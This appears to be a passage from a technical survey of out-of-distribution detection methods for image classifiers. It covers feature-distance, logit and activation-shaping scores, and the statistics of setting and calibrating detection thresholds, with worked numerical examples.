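Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why Mahalanobis distance works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that classify equally well. They found a cause in the length (Euclidean norm) of the feature vector. The method fits normal distributions to the features, and in a thousand dimensions such a distribution puts nearly all its points at about the same distance from the origin. When they drew artificial features from the distributions fitted to SwinV2, a network with 1,024 features, the lengths barely varied, whereas the lengths of the real features varied greatly, both within and between classes.

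Longer feature vectors got larger distances whether or not the image was familiar, which made distance a less reliable measure of familiarity. An OOD image with a short vector therefore passed as in-distribution. Plain black or single-coloured images often produce short vectors because they activate a network only weakly. In ten of 17 sets of such simple synthetic images, the SwinV2 detector accepted at least a tenth of the images as in-distribution.

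Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

The class means, the covariance matrix and the distances all use the normalized features. With this change, the SwinV2 detector passed all 17 tests. The class variances also became more alike, which matters because the method uses one covariance matrix for all classes. A poor fit can concentrate false alarms in a few classes. At the 95 percent threshold, the in-distribution images that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalization and 728 with it.

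Normalization improved on the plain distance for 41 of 44 networks, but it cannot help much where the feature lengths are already regular. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe called augreg, and Müller and Hein show that networks trained this way have features that already fit the normal distributions fairly well.

### Distance to the nearest training images

A detector can also skip the means and covariances and compare a new input directly with the training images. Sun and colleagues normalize the length of the features too, then measure the Euclidean distance to every stored training vector and sort the distances. The score is the negative of the k-th smallest:

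$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The method uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With k above 1, a single odd training image near the input cannot make the input look in-distribution. The method needs no class labels and assumes no particular shape for the data, so a class can form several separate clusters or a long curved band.

The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the score ranks training images by direction alone. Without normalization, FPR95 on an ImageNet network was 61 percentage points higher. Sun and colleagues explain that familiar images tended to have longer vectors on their networks, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein found that familiar images do not always have the longer vectors, but length distorts the distances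 either way.

The score also has a connection to density. If the k-th neighbour of an input lies at distance r, there are k training points within that radius, and a standard estimate of the density of familiar features is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n \, r^{\,d-1}}$$

where n is the number of stored vectors and d the number of features. (The exponent is d − 1 because the normalized vectors lie on the surface of a sphere.) A smaller distance always means a higher estimate, so thresholding the distance is the same as thresholding the estimated density. Sun and colleagues use this to prove that their rule matches the best possible decision rule based on the estimate, provided that OOD features are equally likely anywhere the familiar density is low. Real OOD data need not spread out so evenly. The density is also that of the features, so two images with identical features get identical scores,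 however different they look.

### ViM: features and logits together

The distance scores so far ignore the logits. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) subtracts a penalty from the energy score when features lie outside the usual range of directions. Wang and colleagues build the penalty in four steps.

1. Move the origin of the feature space so that the constants b_k disappear from the formula for the logits.
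2. Find the main subspace, the D directions that account for most of the size of the training features. They use D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for smaller ones.
3. For a new input, remove the part of its feature vector that lies in the main subspace. The remainder is the residual, r(x).
4. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α, the average maximum logit on training images divided by the average length of their residuals.

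The product is the virtual logit. It acts as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and α puts it on the same scale as the real ones. The published score is the softmax probability of this extra class, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs. A strictly increasing function and a change of sign turn it into a simpler form that gives the same decisions:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert_2$$

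The first term is the energy score. In the earlier three-class example, the input with logits of 10, 8 and 0 had an energy score of 10.13, and the input with logits of 4, 0 and 0 had a score of 4.04. If their virtual logits were 9 and 1, their ViM scores would be 1.13 and 3.04, reversing their order.

Wang and colleagues argue that each term covers a weakness of the other. The logits miss changes that do not affect any class. The residual has no information about which class an input resembles, so it is poor at detecting images that differ from the training data in fine detail. Their results support this. Photographs of textures had long residuals, averaging 8.16 in length on one network, and the residual alone detected them well. Residuals for photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection averaged 4.65, and ViM performed worse on them than a simpler score based on the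 softmax probabilities. The residual measures activity in directions that familiar images hardly use, whereas the relative Mahalanobis score does nearly the opposite and discards every direction that does not separate the classes.

### fDBD: distance to the decision boundaries

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure how far the features would have to move for the classifier to change its answer. The boundary between the predicted class ŷ and another class k is the set of points where their logits are equal. Because the logits are linear in the features, the distance to that boundary has a simple formula:

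$$D_k(x) = \frac{f_{\hat y}(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert w_{\hat y} - w_k \rVert_2}$$

This can be slightly less than the true distance, because a third class may lie between the input and the region of class k. It is exact for the nearest boundary, and on average the error was below 1.5 percent. The fDBD score averages these distances and divides by how far the features lie from the mean of all training features, μ₀:

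$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \hat y} \frac{D_k(x)}{\lVert h(x) - \mu_0 \rVert_2}$$

If all the weight vectors were equally far apart, the average distance to the decision boundaries would rank inputs exactly as ODIN does at a very high temperature, by the average gap between the top logit and the rest. The main novelty is therefore dividing by the distance from the mean. Liu and Qin found that familiar images usually lie farther from the boundaries, but that this distance grows for all images as they move away from the mean. Without the division, an unfamiliar image far from the mean could be mistaken for a familiar one closer to it. Dividing compares images at similar distances from the mean.

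If every pair of weight vectors is one unit apart, the two three-class inputs from earlier have average distances of 6 and 4 to the boundaries. If the first input lies 12 units from the mean and the second 5, their scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the second ranks as more familiar. Dividing by the distance from the mean works much like the normalization in Mahalanobis++. Moving a feature vector twice as far from the mean in the same direction also roughly doubles its average distance to the boundaries, so the score stays about the same.

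### Changing the features or weights before computing energy

Another group of methods keeps the energy score but computes it from a second set of logits, produced for detection. The classifier's label can still come from the original logits, so these methods need not reduce accuracy on accepted inputs.

**ReAct** caps every penultimate activation at a constant c:

$$\bar h_i(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c)$$

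Clipping has one parameter, the threshold, which is usually set at a percentile of the activations on familiar data. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) uses the 90th percentile, which was 1.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper found that familiar images activated that network's units at a fairly even average level, while unfamiliar images produced sharp peaks in a few units. These peaks inflate the logits and therefore the energy score. Clipping lowers the peaks and leaves most of the activations of familiar images unchanged.

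**DICE** removes weights from the last layer. For each class k and unit i, Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, compute the average contribution of the unit to the logit on familiar data:

$$v_{k,i} = w_{k,i} \cdot \text{average of } h_i$$

Sun and Li set a chosen share of the weights to zero and keep those that contribute most to the logits. They observed that only some units contribute much to a class's logit on familiar images, while unfamiliar images also activate many others erratically. Adding up these erratic contributions makes the logits of unfamiliar images vary more, so more of them land above the threshold. Removing the weights reduces this variation. On a CIFAR-100 network, most of the benefit came from removing the first 10 percent of weights, whose contributions are the lowest, often negative, and vary the most on unfamiliar images. Removing 99 percent made detection worse again.

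**ASH**, short for activation shaping, prunes the activations of each image and rescales the rest. Djurisic and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, set the smallest activations to zero, up to a chosen percentile such as the 90th. In the version that performs the rescaling, the surviving activations are then multiplied by

$$\exp\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

where s₁ is the sum of the activations before pruning and s₂ the sum afterwards. The reasoning behind ASH is that large networks represent an image in far more detail than classification requires, so a heavily simplified version loses little and may make unfamiliar images easier to spot.

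**SCALE**, a later method by Xu and colleagues, computes the same factor but applies it to all the activations without pruning any, so the percentile only affects s₂. They argue that pruning harms detection and that ASH's benefit comes from scaling. The factor is larger when the activations are spread more evenly, because the largest ones then make up less of the total. If familiar images have more even activations, their energy scores rise more than those of unfamiliar images.

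In an invented example with five units, a familiar input has activations of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and an unfamiliar one has 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 4.0. The predicted class gives each unit a weight of 1, so its logit is the sum of the activations. The energy score mostly follows the largest logit.

| Change | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| ReAct with a cap of 1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
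| DICE, keeping the first three weights | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Pruning to the two largest activations | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| ASH, the same pruning plus scaling | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| SCALE, the same factors without pruning | 32.8 | 12.8 |

Without any change, the unfamiliar input has the higher logit. Pruning alone widens the gap, and scaling reverses the order. DICE works here because the peak of 4.0 is in the unit that the familiar input uses least. If the peak were in the first unit, DICE would keep it, but ReAct would still clip it.

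### What the methods store and how long they take

All these methods need access to the network's internals, so they cannot run on a commercial system that returns only probabilities. Their other requirements differ greatly. The table gives the approximate amount of data each method stores for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's thousand classes.

| Method | Stored from the training data | Size |
|---|---|---|
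| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | class means, shared covariance | 6 million numbers |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus the background mean and covariance | 10 million numbers |
| k-th nearest neighbour | features of every training image | 2.6 billion numbers |
| ViM | directions outside the main subspace, α | 2 million numbers |
| fDBD | mean of the training features | 2,048 numbers |
| ReAct | the cap c | 1 number |
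| DICE | which weights to keep | 2 million yes-or-no entries |
| ASH, SCALE | nothing | none |

Only the Mahalanobis methods require class labels. The nearest-neighbour index takes up about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision, but Sun and colleagues got almost the same detection results from a random 1 percent of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10. The full index raised the time per image from about 7 milliseconds to about 10, while the smaller index added no measurable time.

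ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE add a simple operation on the features and a second pass through the last layer, which is a tiny part of a modern network. fDBD mostly reuses the logits and can look up the distances between weight vectors in a precomputed table. Liu and Qin measured 0.53 milliseconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with or without fDBD. Finding the boundary distances by repeated optimization took almost a second.

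Mahalanobis distance has a reputation for being slow. With the features already extracted, Wang and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to compute ViM for 17,632 images and over 2,100 seconds for Mahalanobis distance. Much of that gap is probably avoidable. With 2,048 features, computing the formula separately for each of a thousand classes takes about 4 billion multiplications per image. Multiplying the features and class means by the square root of Σ⁻¹ first reduces the formula to ordinary Euclidean distance and cuts this to about 6 million.

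### Why a method can fail on another network

ReAct, ASH and SCALE depend on how activations behave in a particular kind of network. Sun and colleagues trace the activation peaks in their ResNet-50 to batch normalization, which rescales each activation by its mean and variance on the training data, values that are wrong for unfamiliar images. The peaks disappeared when they used values computed from a batch of unfamiliar images instead. Batch normalization cannot be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalization had similarly uneven activations and also benefited from ReAct.

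BATS, from *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, relies on batch normalization more directly. It clips activations that fall more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below the mean, and takes the mean and standard deviation from the parameters of the normalization step. Using these parameters avoids a pass over the training data, but is possible only if the network has batch normalization.

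ASH and SCALE work most naturally with activations that are never negative. ResNets produce these with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Many vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no ReLU just before the last layer, so their features can be positive or negative. The factor then no longer measures how evenly the activity is spread. For example, features of 2, 1, −1 and −2 have a sum s₁ of zero, so the ratio s₁/s₂ is also zero even though the units are active. In Müller and Hein's tests, ASH accepted more than 95 percent of OOD images on 25 of 44 networks, making it worse on those networks than a random score, which would accept 95 percent on average.

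A percentile that suits ReAct on one network can be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues found that the 90th percentile worked much worse than the 99th on a transformer and on BiT, a large relative of the ResNet. Even with the 99th, ReAct was no better than chance on RepVGG, a convolutional network with batch normalization and ReLUs, although the energy score without ReAct worked moderately well.

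The theory behind ReAct suggests one possible reason it went wrong on RepVGG. Sun and colleagues prove that clipping lowers the logits of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, assuming that each class's weights add up to a positive number. They say this assumption loses no generality, because adding the same constant to all the weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. But adding the constant shifts all of an input's logits by an equal amount that varies from input to input, so it does change the energy. If a class's weights add up to a negative number, reducing all the activations equally raises its logit, so clipping could make an unfamiliar image look more familiar. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happened on RepVGG.

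A score's performance can also differ between networks with the same architecture. Müller and Hein tested ReAct on two ResNet-50s with different training, using the same OOD images. ReAct accepted 42 percent of the images as in-distribution on a network trained to place images of the same class close together in feature space, and over 99 percent on the other.

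## What does it mean that the threshold is independent of the unseen distribution?

ReAct's very different error rates on the two ResNet-50s came at the same ID recall of 95 percent. Setting the threshold on familiar data fixes the ID recall and leaves the false positive rate open. Let F_in(s) be the share of ID inputs that score below s, and F_out(s) the same share for OOD inputs. If no scores tie at the threshold,

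$$\lambda = F_{\text{in}}^{-1}(0.05), \qquad \text{FPR95} = 1 - F_{\text{out}}(\lambda)$$

F_out does not appear in the formula for λ, so the same λ applies to every OOD dataset. If the unfamiliar images were X-rays instead of house numbers, λ would not change. This holds only if the score was also fixed without OOD data, which was not the case for ODIN.

Once λ is fixed, the false positive rate depends only on the OOD distribution. It equals the share of OOD scores above λ, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, even though λ itself does not depend on that distribution.

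Using the same CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance score and threshold throughout, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 6 percent on the iSUN dataset, 9 percent on house numbers, 23 percent on textures, 68 percent on LSUN and 84 percent on Places365. Even the kind of picture doesn't reliably predict the rate, since iSUN, LSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes, though differences in cropping and resizing may explain part of the gap. Liang and colleagues found low false positive rates at their 95 percent threshold on all the OOD datasets in one comparison. Those low rates were specific to the datasets, since ODIN accepted most images from the CIFAR-100 classes that Liang and colleagues held out.

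### A test with a known size and an unknown power

The threshold can be read as a significance test with "this input is ID" as the null hypothesis. The size of the test is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, here 5 percent. Its power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true, here the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) expresses FPR95 as one minus the power of the test at level 0.05.

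Each input also has a p-value, which *DSDE* (2024) defines as the share of ID inputs that score lower. Lee, Park and Kang study systems that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. In one of their examples, the system labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. Compared with familiar boxes of similar size, the giraffe has a p-value of 0.002, so the detector rejects it, while a real horse has a p-value of 0.92. Computing these p-values takes only ID scores. The giraffe's p-value means that only about 0.2 percent of familiar boxes score so low, not that the giraffe has a 0.2 percent chance of being familiar.

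A detector's power depends on the alternative distribution it is tested against, and the OOD detection problem does not specify one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the alternative as a family of candidate distributions, and *DSDE* allows any distribution other than the ID one. The detector's power therefore has no defined value until someone specifies the OOD data.

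Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, call it "very easy" to control the first kind of error, wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis, because the null hypothesis alone determines its probability. They wanted a good test to reject true hypotheses rarely and false ones sufficiently often, but the 95 percent threshold secures only the first of these. A detector that ignored the image and rejected one input in twenty at random would also accept 95 percent of in-distribution inputs, but it would detect only 5 percent of out-of-distribution inputs, whatever their distribution.

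Modern proofs have the same limit. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) build a detector on a generative model, calibrate it with ID data, and prove that its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, with a margin that shrinks as the calibration set grows. They note that a worse generative model should miss more OOD inputs but doesn't affect the false alarm rate, so the guarantee holds for good and bad detectors alike. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUROC of 94.6 percent against house numbers and 67.1 percent against celebrity faces.

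Bomatter and colleagues claim "strict control of false positive rates", but they count a rejected ID input as a false positive, so the claim concerns false alarms. They say that they cannot control the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID without assumptions about how the OOD distribution relates to the ID one. They derive a formula for this share, but only for an invented family of OOD distributions in which a single parameter sets how far the data spreads. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests whole batches of tabular data for a shift, also proves control of false alarms only. Its bound on power can become vacuous for near-OOD shifts, even where the detector works in practice.

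### One threshold against four distributions

Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five percent of them lie below −1.645, so λ = −1.645. Now suppose the OOD scores follow the same bell curve shifted down by d. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

| Shift d | λ | FPR95 | Power | AUROC |
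|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.645 | 74% | 26% | 76% |
| 2 | −1.645 | 36% | 64% | 92% |
| 3 | −1.645 | 9% | 91% | 98% |
| 4 | −1.645 | 1% | 99% | 99.8% |

A user who has only ID data sees the same bell curve and the same threshold of −1.645 in every row, and cannot tell from the calibration set which row applies. The rows differ a great deal, and even a detector with an AUROC of 92 percent accepts more than a third of OOD inputs.

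The table could also include OOD inputs that score higher than familiar ones, which happens with real networks, as it did with ASH. With no shift, the detector accepts 95 percent of OOD inputs. If they scored one unit higher than familiar ones, it would accept 99.6 percent.

An average false positive rate can hide such cases. If half the OOD inputs come from the distribution with d = 1 and half from the one with d = 4, the overall rate is 37 percent, almost the same as for d = 2, but the detector would miss three in four of the inputs from d = 1. The five results for Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 average 38 percent, which is the rate a user would get if their OOD inputs came equally from all five datasets. A user whose inputs resembled Places365 would get 84 percent.

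### How GROOD sets its operating point

GROOD, a detector from Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, builds size and power into its design. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts, and trains two very simple classifiers on them. One is a single linear layer, and the other picks the class with the nearest mean. Each image therefore gets two numbers for a given class, a logit and a measure of closeness to the class mean. For each class, GROOD looks for the rule that solves

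$$\text{minimize } P_{\text{out}}(\text{accept}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.05, the goal is the most powerful test of size 5 percent. Neyman and Pearson showed that this test accepts an input when the ratio of its ID density to its OOD density exceeds a constant. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this ratio is the best possible score, but computing it requires the OOD density.

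GROOD fits a normal distribution to the two numbers for each ID class. It uses no OOD images, and instead assumes that OOD data follows a much broader normal distribution centred on zero. This assumption affects which familiar inputs the detector rejects, but the constant is then chosen so that the share rejected is still ε. If real OOD data looks different, the false alarm rate stays the same, though the test may lose power. A poor fit to the ID data, however, would change the real false alarm rate.

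Vojíř and colleagues use the same ε for every class because a single threshold on the logits rejects some classes far more often than others. Lee, Park and Kang use an invented example to show how uneven rejection can weaken detection. Half the boxes are small and half are large. Small ID boxes have distances around 10 and large ones around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD boxes lie 2 units farther out in each group. A single 95 percent threshold rejects 10 percent of the small ID boxes and almost none of the large boxes, whether ID or OOD, giving an FPR95 of 62 percent. Separate thresholds for each size reject 5 percent of the ID boxes in both groups and lower FPR95 to 36 percent. Both approaches set thresholds using only ID data, so better use of that data can raise the power, although it cannot guarantee any particular value.

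GROOD's formal objective was the same in every test, but its results varied widely. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 95 percent recall, it accepted no more than about 1 percent of house numbers, handwritten digits, textures or Places365 scenes, but 11 percent of TinyImageNet and 13 percent of CIFAR-100. When the task was to tell known aircraft variants from similar unknown ones, its AUROC on the hardest split was 54 percent, barely above chance.

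### Capping the false positive rate instead

A user may care more about accepted OOD inputs than about false alarms. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, give the example of a system that reads brain scans. Sending a normal scan to a doctor costs some time, while labelling an unlisted disease as normal could be far worse. They point out that false positive rates at 95 percent recall ranged from 60 to 96 percent in the *OpenOOD* benchmark. They would rather cap the false positive rate at 5 percent and choose the lowest threshold that respects the cap:

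$$\lambda_{\text{cap}} = F_{\text{out}}^{-1}(0.95)$$

This time F_in is missing from the threshold's definition. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that changing the ID data or how common OOD inputs are would not move this threshold, but changing the OOD data would. The capped threshold is independent of the ID distribution in the same way that λ is independent of the OOD distribution, and its ID recall is as uncertain as FPR95 is under the usual rule.

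In the normal example, the capped threshold is 1.645 − d:

| Shift d | λ_cap | False positive rate | ID recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 5% | 26% |
| 2 | −0.355 | 5% | 64% |
| 3 | −1.355 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | −2.355 | 5% | 99% |

At d = 1, the cap would reject about three quarters of familiar inputs. At d = 4, the capped threshold is below −1.645, so it accepts more inputs of both kinds than the usual threshold does.

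"95 percent true positive rate" can refer to either rule. If a paper treats OOD data as the positive class, it means that the detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs, which caps misses at 5 percent. The threshold then changes with each OOD test dataset. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) objects to such evaluations because a deployed detector needs a single threshold that is not tailored to one OOD dataset.

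In the normal example, both versions of FPR95 give the same number only because the two bell curves have the same width. With d = 2 and OOD scores spread twice as widely as ID scores, the detector accepts 43 percent of OOD inputs at 95 percent ID recall, but it has to reject 90 percent of ID inputs to catch 95 percent of OOD inputs.

### Why the usual rule controls the error on familiar data

The main reason to set the threshold without OOD data is that ID data is usually plentiful, while the OOD inputs to come are unknown. Collecting a few OOD examples in advance doesn't solve the problem, because later ones may come from a different distribution. Vishwakarma and colleagues make this argument against relying on a small, fixed OOD sample. In the normal example, suppose a hospital collects OOD scans with d = 3 and sets the capped threshold at −1.355. If the scans that arrive later have d =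 1, the detector accepts 64 percent of them instead of 5 percent.

The 95 percent threshold would do even worse on those scans, accepting 74 percent of them. Its advantage is that it comes with no guarantee about OOD inputs that could fail, and its ID recall is still 95 percent, whereas the guarantee behind the cap has failed. Methods that learn a capped threshold from human labels during use don't fully avoid this problem either, since the guarantees of *ASAT* (2025), for example, assume that the OOD distribution stays the same.

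In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) fitted each detector to one ID and one OOD dataset, then tested it with a different OOD dataset, in 308 combinations. A neural network trained to tell the first two datasets apart did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 68 percent with the new OOD data, where guessing would score 50 percent.

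A threshold is a single number, so it cannot overfit as badly as a whole network. Consistent with this, Shafaei and colleagues found that the more flexible methods were the most prone to optimistic results. But even ODIN, which did best on their more realistic images, had an average accuracy below 80 percent. Some of that error comes from the scores themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly a threshold alone transfers. It does show that good results on one OOD dataset are weak evidence of good results on another.

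### What a user can claim

After setting λ, a user can say that the detector will accept about 95 percent of new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set, whatever unfamiliar inputs arrive alongside them. This does not let them claim that it will also reject 95 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. If they have tested the detector on an OOD dataset, they can report the false positive rate for that dataset by name.

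The 95 percent is also not the probability that an individual decision is correct. Neyman and Pearson wrote that a rule of this kind "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case H is true". Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them OOD with d = 1. On average, the detector accepts 855 in-distribution inputs and 74 OOD inputs, and rejects 45 in-distribution inputs and 26 OOD inputs. About 8 percent of the accepted inputs are OOD, and 63 percent of the rejected ones are in-distribution. These shares depend on how common OOD inputs are and how they score, and the calibration set contains no information about either.

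A low rejection rate is not evidence that few inputs are unfamiliar. In this example the detector rejects 7.1 percent of the stream, not much more than the 5 percent it would reject if every input were familiar. If unfamiliar inputs had the same distribution of scores as familiar ones, the detector would reject 5 percent of the stream no matter how many inputs were unfamiliar.

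## Does 95 percent recall hold on new in-distribution data?

The threshold λ is chosen to give 95 percent recall on the calibration set. Recall on new in-distribution (ID) data can differ because a finite calibration set gives an imprecise estimate of the 5th percentile of ID scores, and because ID data may change after calibration. Statistical theory gives the size of the estimation error in advance. The error from changes in the data can be much larger, and the calibration set contains no information about it.

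### How much recall varies by chance

Two hospitals that collect separate calibration sets from the same source will get slightly different thresholds, and therefore different false alarm rates on new data. Assume that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, without ties, and let λ be the ℓ-th lowest of n calibration scores. The share of new ID inputs that score below λ then follows a Beta distribution:

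$$F_{\text{in}}(\lambda) \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell)$$

This follows from replacing each score with the share of all ID inputs that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whichever score is used. The false alarm rate is therefore the ℓ-th lowest of n uniform random numbers, which has exactly this Beta distribution.

The average of the distribution is ℓ/(n + 1). For a target of 5 percent, ℓ is 5 percent of n + 1, rounded down:

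| Calibration images | λ is the | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate | Range for 90 percent of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th lowest score | 2.1 points | 2.0 to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 0.7 points | 3.9 to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest | 0.2 points | 4.6 to 5.4% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many images. A hundred images are too few for most purposes, since a user who expects to reject 5 percent of familiar inputs could easily reject 8 percent.

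Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested the law on more than 530,000 extra images from the SVHN house-number dataset, which they divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they found the threshold for a 10 percent false alarm rate and measured the actual rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The law predicts that these rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had almost exactly the predicted parameters.

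The n in the formula counts independent inputs, and there may be far fewer of those than images. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 100 videos can leave λ about as uncertain as 100 separate images would. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, with a robot that predicts the results of its own movements and avoids those it cannot predict reliably. Because each step of a movement depends on the steps before it, they reduced each recorded trajectory to one number, a high quantile of the uncertainty along it, and calibrated on whole trajectories.

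### The "plus one" correction

The simple percentile rule is also slightly biased. In the earlier example with 20 calibration images, λ was 4.6, the second-lowest score. One of the 20 images scored below it, so the false alarm rate on the calibration images was 5 percent. The expected rate on new familiar images is higher, 2/21 or 9.5 percent, because a new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions among the 20 calibration scores, and the lowest two positions are below 4.6.

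Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into statements with guaranteed error rates, avoids this bias by counting the new input along with the calibration inputs. Its p-value for an input x is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

where x₁, …, xₙ are the calibration inputs. Without the "plus one", an input that scored below the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero. That would mean that no familiar input ever scores so low, which 20 images cannot establish.

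The guarantee follows from the ranks. If x is ID and there are no ties, its rank among the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1, and p(x) is that rank divided by n + 1. The p-value is at most t when the rank is at most t(n + 1), so

$$P\big(p(x) \le t\big) = \frac{\lfloor t(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le t$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the inequality still holds when they occur. The proof assumes only that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than full independence.

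Rejecting every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives the thresholds in the table above. With 20 images, λ drops from 4.6 to 3.1, the lowest calibration score, and the expected false alarm rate becomes 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The lower threshold also accepts more out-of-distribution (OOD) images, three of the five in the example instead of two. With 10,000 images, the correction moves λ by one position and changes the expected false alarm rate by about 0.01 percentage points. With fewer than 19 images, even the lowest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the corrected detector rejects nothing.

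### A guarantee for most calibration sets

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, so recall can fall below 95 percent with the one they have. With 100 images and the corrected threshold, about 44 percent of calibration sets give a false alarm rate above 5 percent, and the user cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

A calibration-conditional guarantee is stricter. The user chooses a small risk δ and sets λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. To meet this guarantee, λ should be the ℓ-th lowest calibration score, where ℓ is the largest value for which the Beta law gives a probability of at most δ that the false alarm rate exceeds 5 percent. For δ = 10 percent, λ is the 2nd lowest of 100 scores, the 41st lowest of 1,000 or the 472nd lowest of 10,000. The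 average false alarm rates are then 2.0, 4.1 and 4.7 percent. With a small calibration set, the stricter guarantee therefore requires a much lower threshold, which admits more OOD inputs, but with a large set the threshold is only slightly lower.

Novello and colleagues apply the same idea to benchmark results. They count OOD data as the positive class, so their version of FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95 percent of the OOD images. They raise each measured rate to an upper bound, using a method that keeps the true rate below the bound at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. These are some of their results on *OpenOOD* for δ = 1 percent:

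| Score | Test | ID images rejected, measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 34.5% | 36.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Energy | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| ASH | ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 26.3% | 29.5% |

Most corrections were between 2 and 3 points, and AUROC usually fell by 1 or 2. Novello and colleagues consider these changes small enough for practical use but large enough to matter on benchmarks where the best method often leads by a fraction of a point. A corrected figure is unlikely to be too optimistic, they add, but it is not necessarily closer to the truth. The correction accounts for error from the finite ID sample but not from the finite OOD sample.

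### Why training images give the wrong threshold

All these guarantees require calibration images that were not used in training. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so the training images tend to get higher scores, and a threshold computed from them is too high. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread and the training scores average 0.3 standard deviations higher, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of the training images accepts only 91 percent of new familiar images. More training images do not correct this, because the gap is a bias, not a sampling error.

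Setting λ on the training images is also a problem for scores that compare an input with stored training data, because each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 would therefore set λ to zero and reject every new image that was not an exact copy of a training image.

Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of the problem when the training images used to estimate the class means and covariance matrix also set the threshold. For a network with 512 normally distributed features and ten well-separated classes of equal size, the squared distance of the training images from their class means averages exactly 512. With 50,000 training images, new familiar images average about 517, and the threshold rejects about 7 percent of them. With 2,000 training images, new ones average nearly 700, and the threshold rejects more than 99 percent.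 A held-out calibration set avoids the problem because its images lie as far from the class means as new ones do.

Benchmarks rarely reveal when recall on new ID data misses 95 percent. To compute FPR95, evaluators normally set the threshold on the ID test images, so recall on those images is 95 percent by construction, even if a threshold that a user had set beforehand would give 85 percent. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD data as the positive class, so it sets the threshold on the OOD test images instead.

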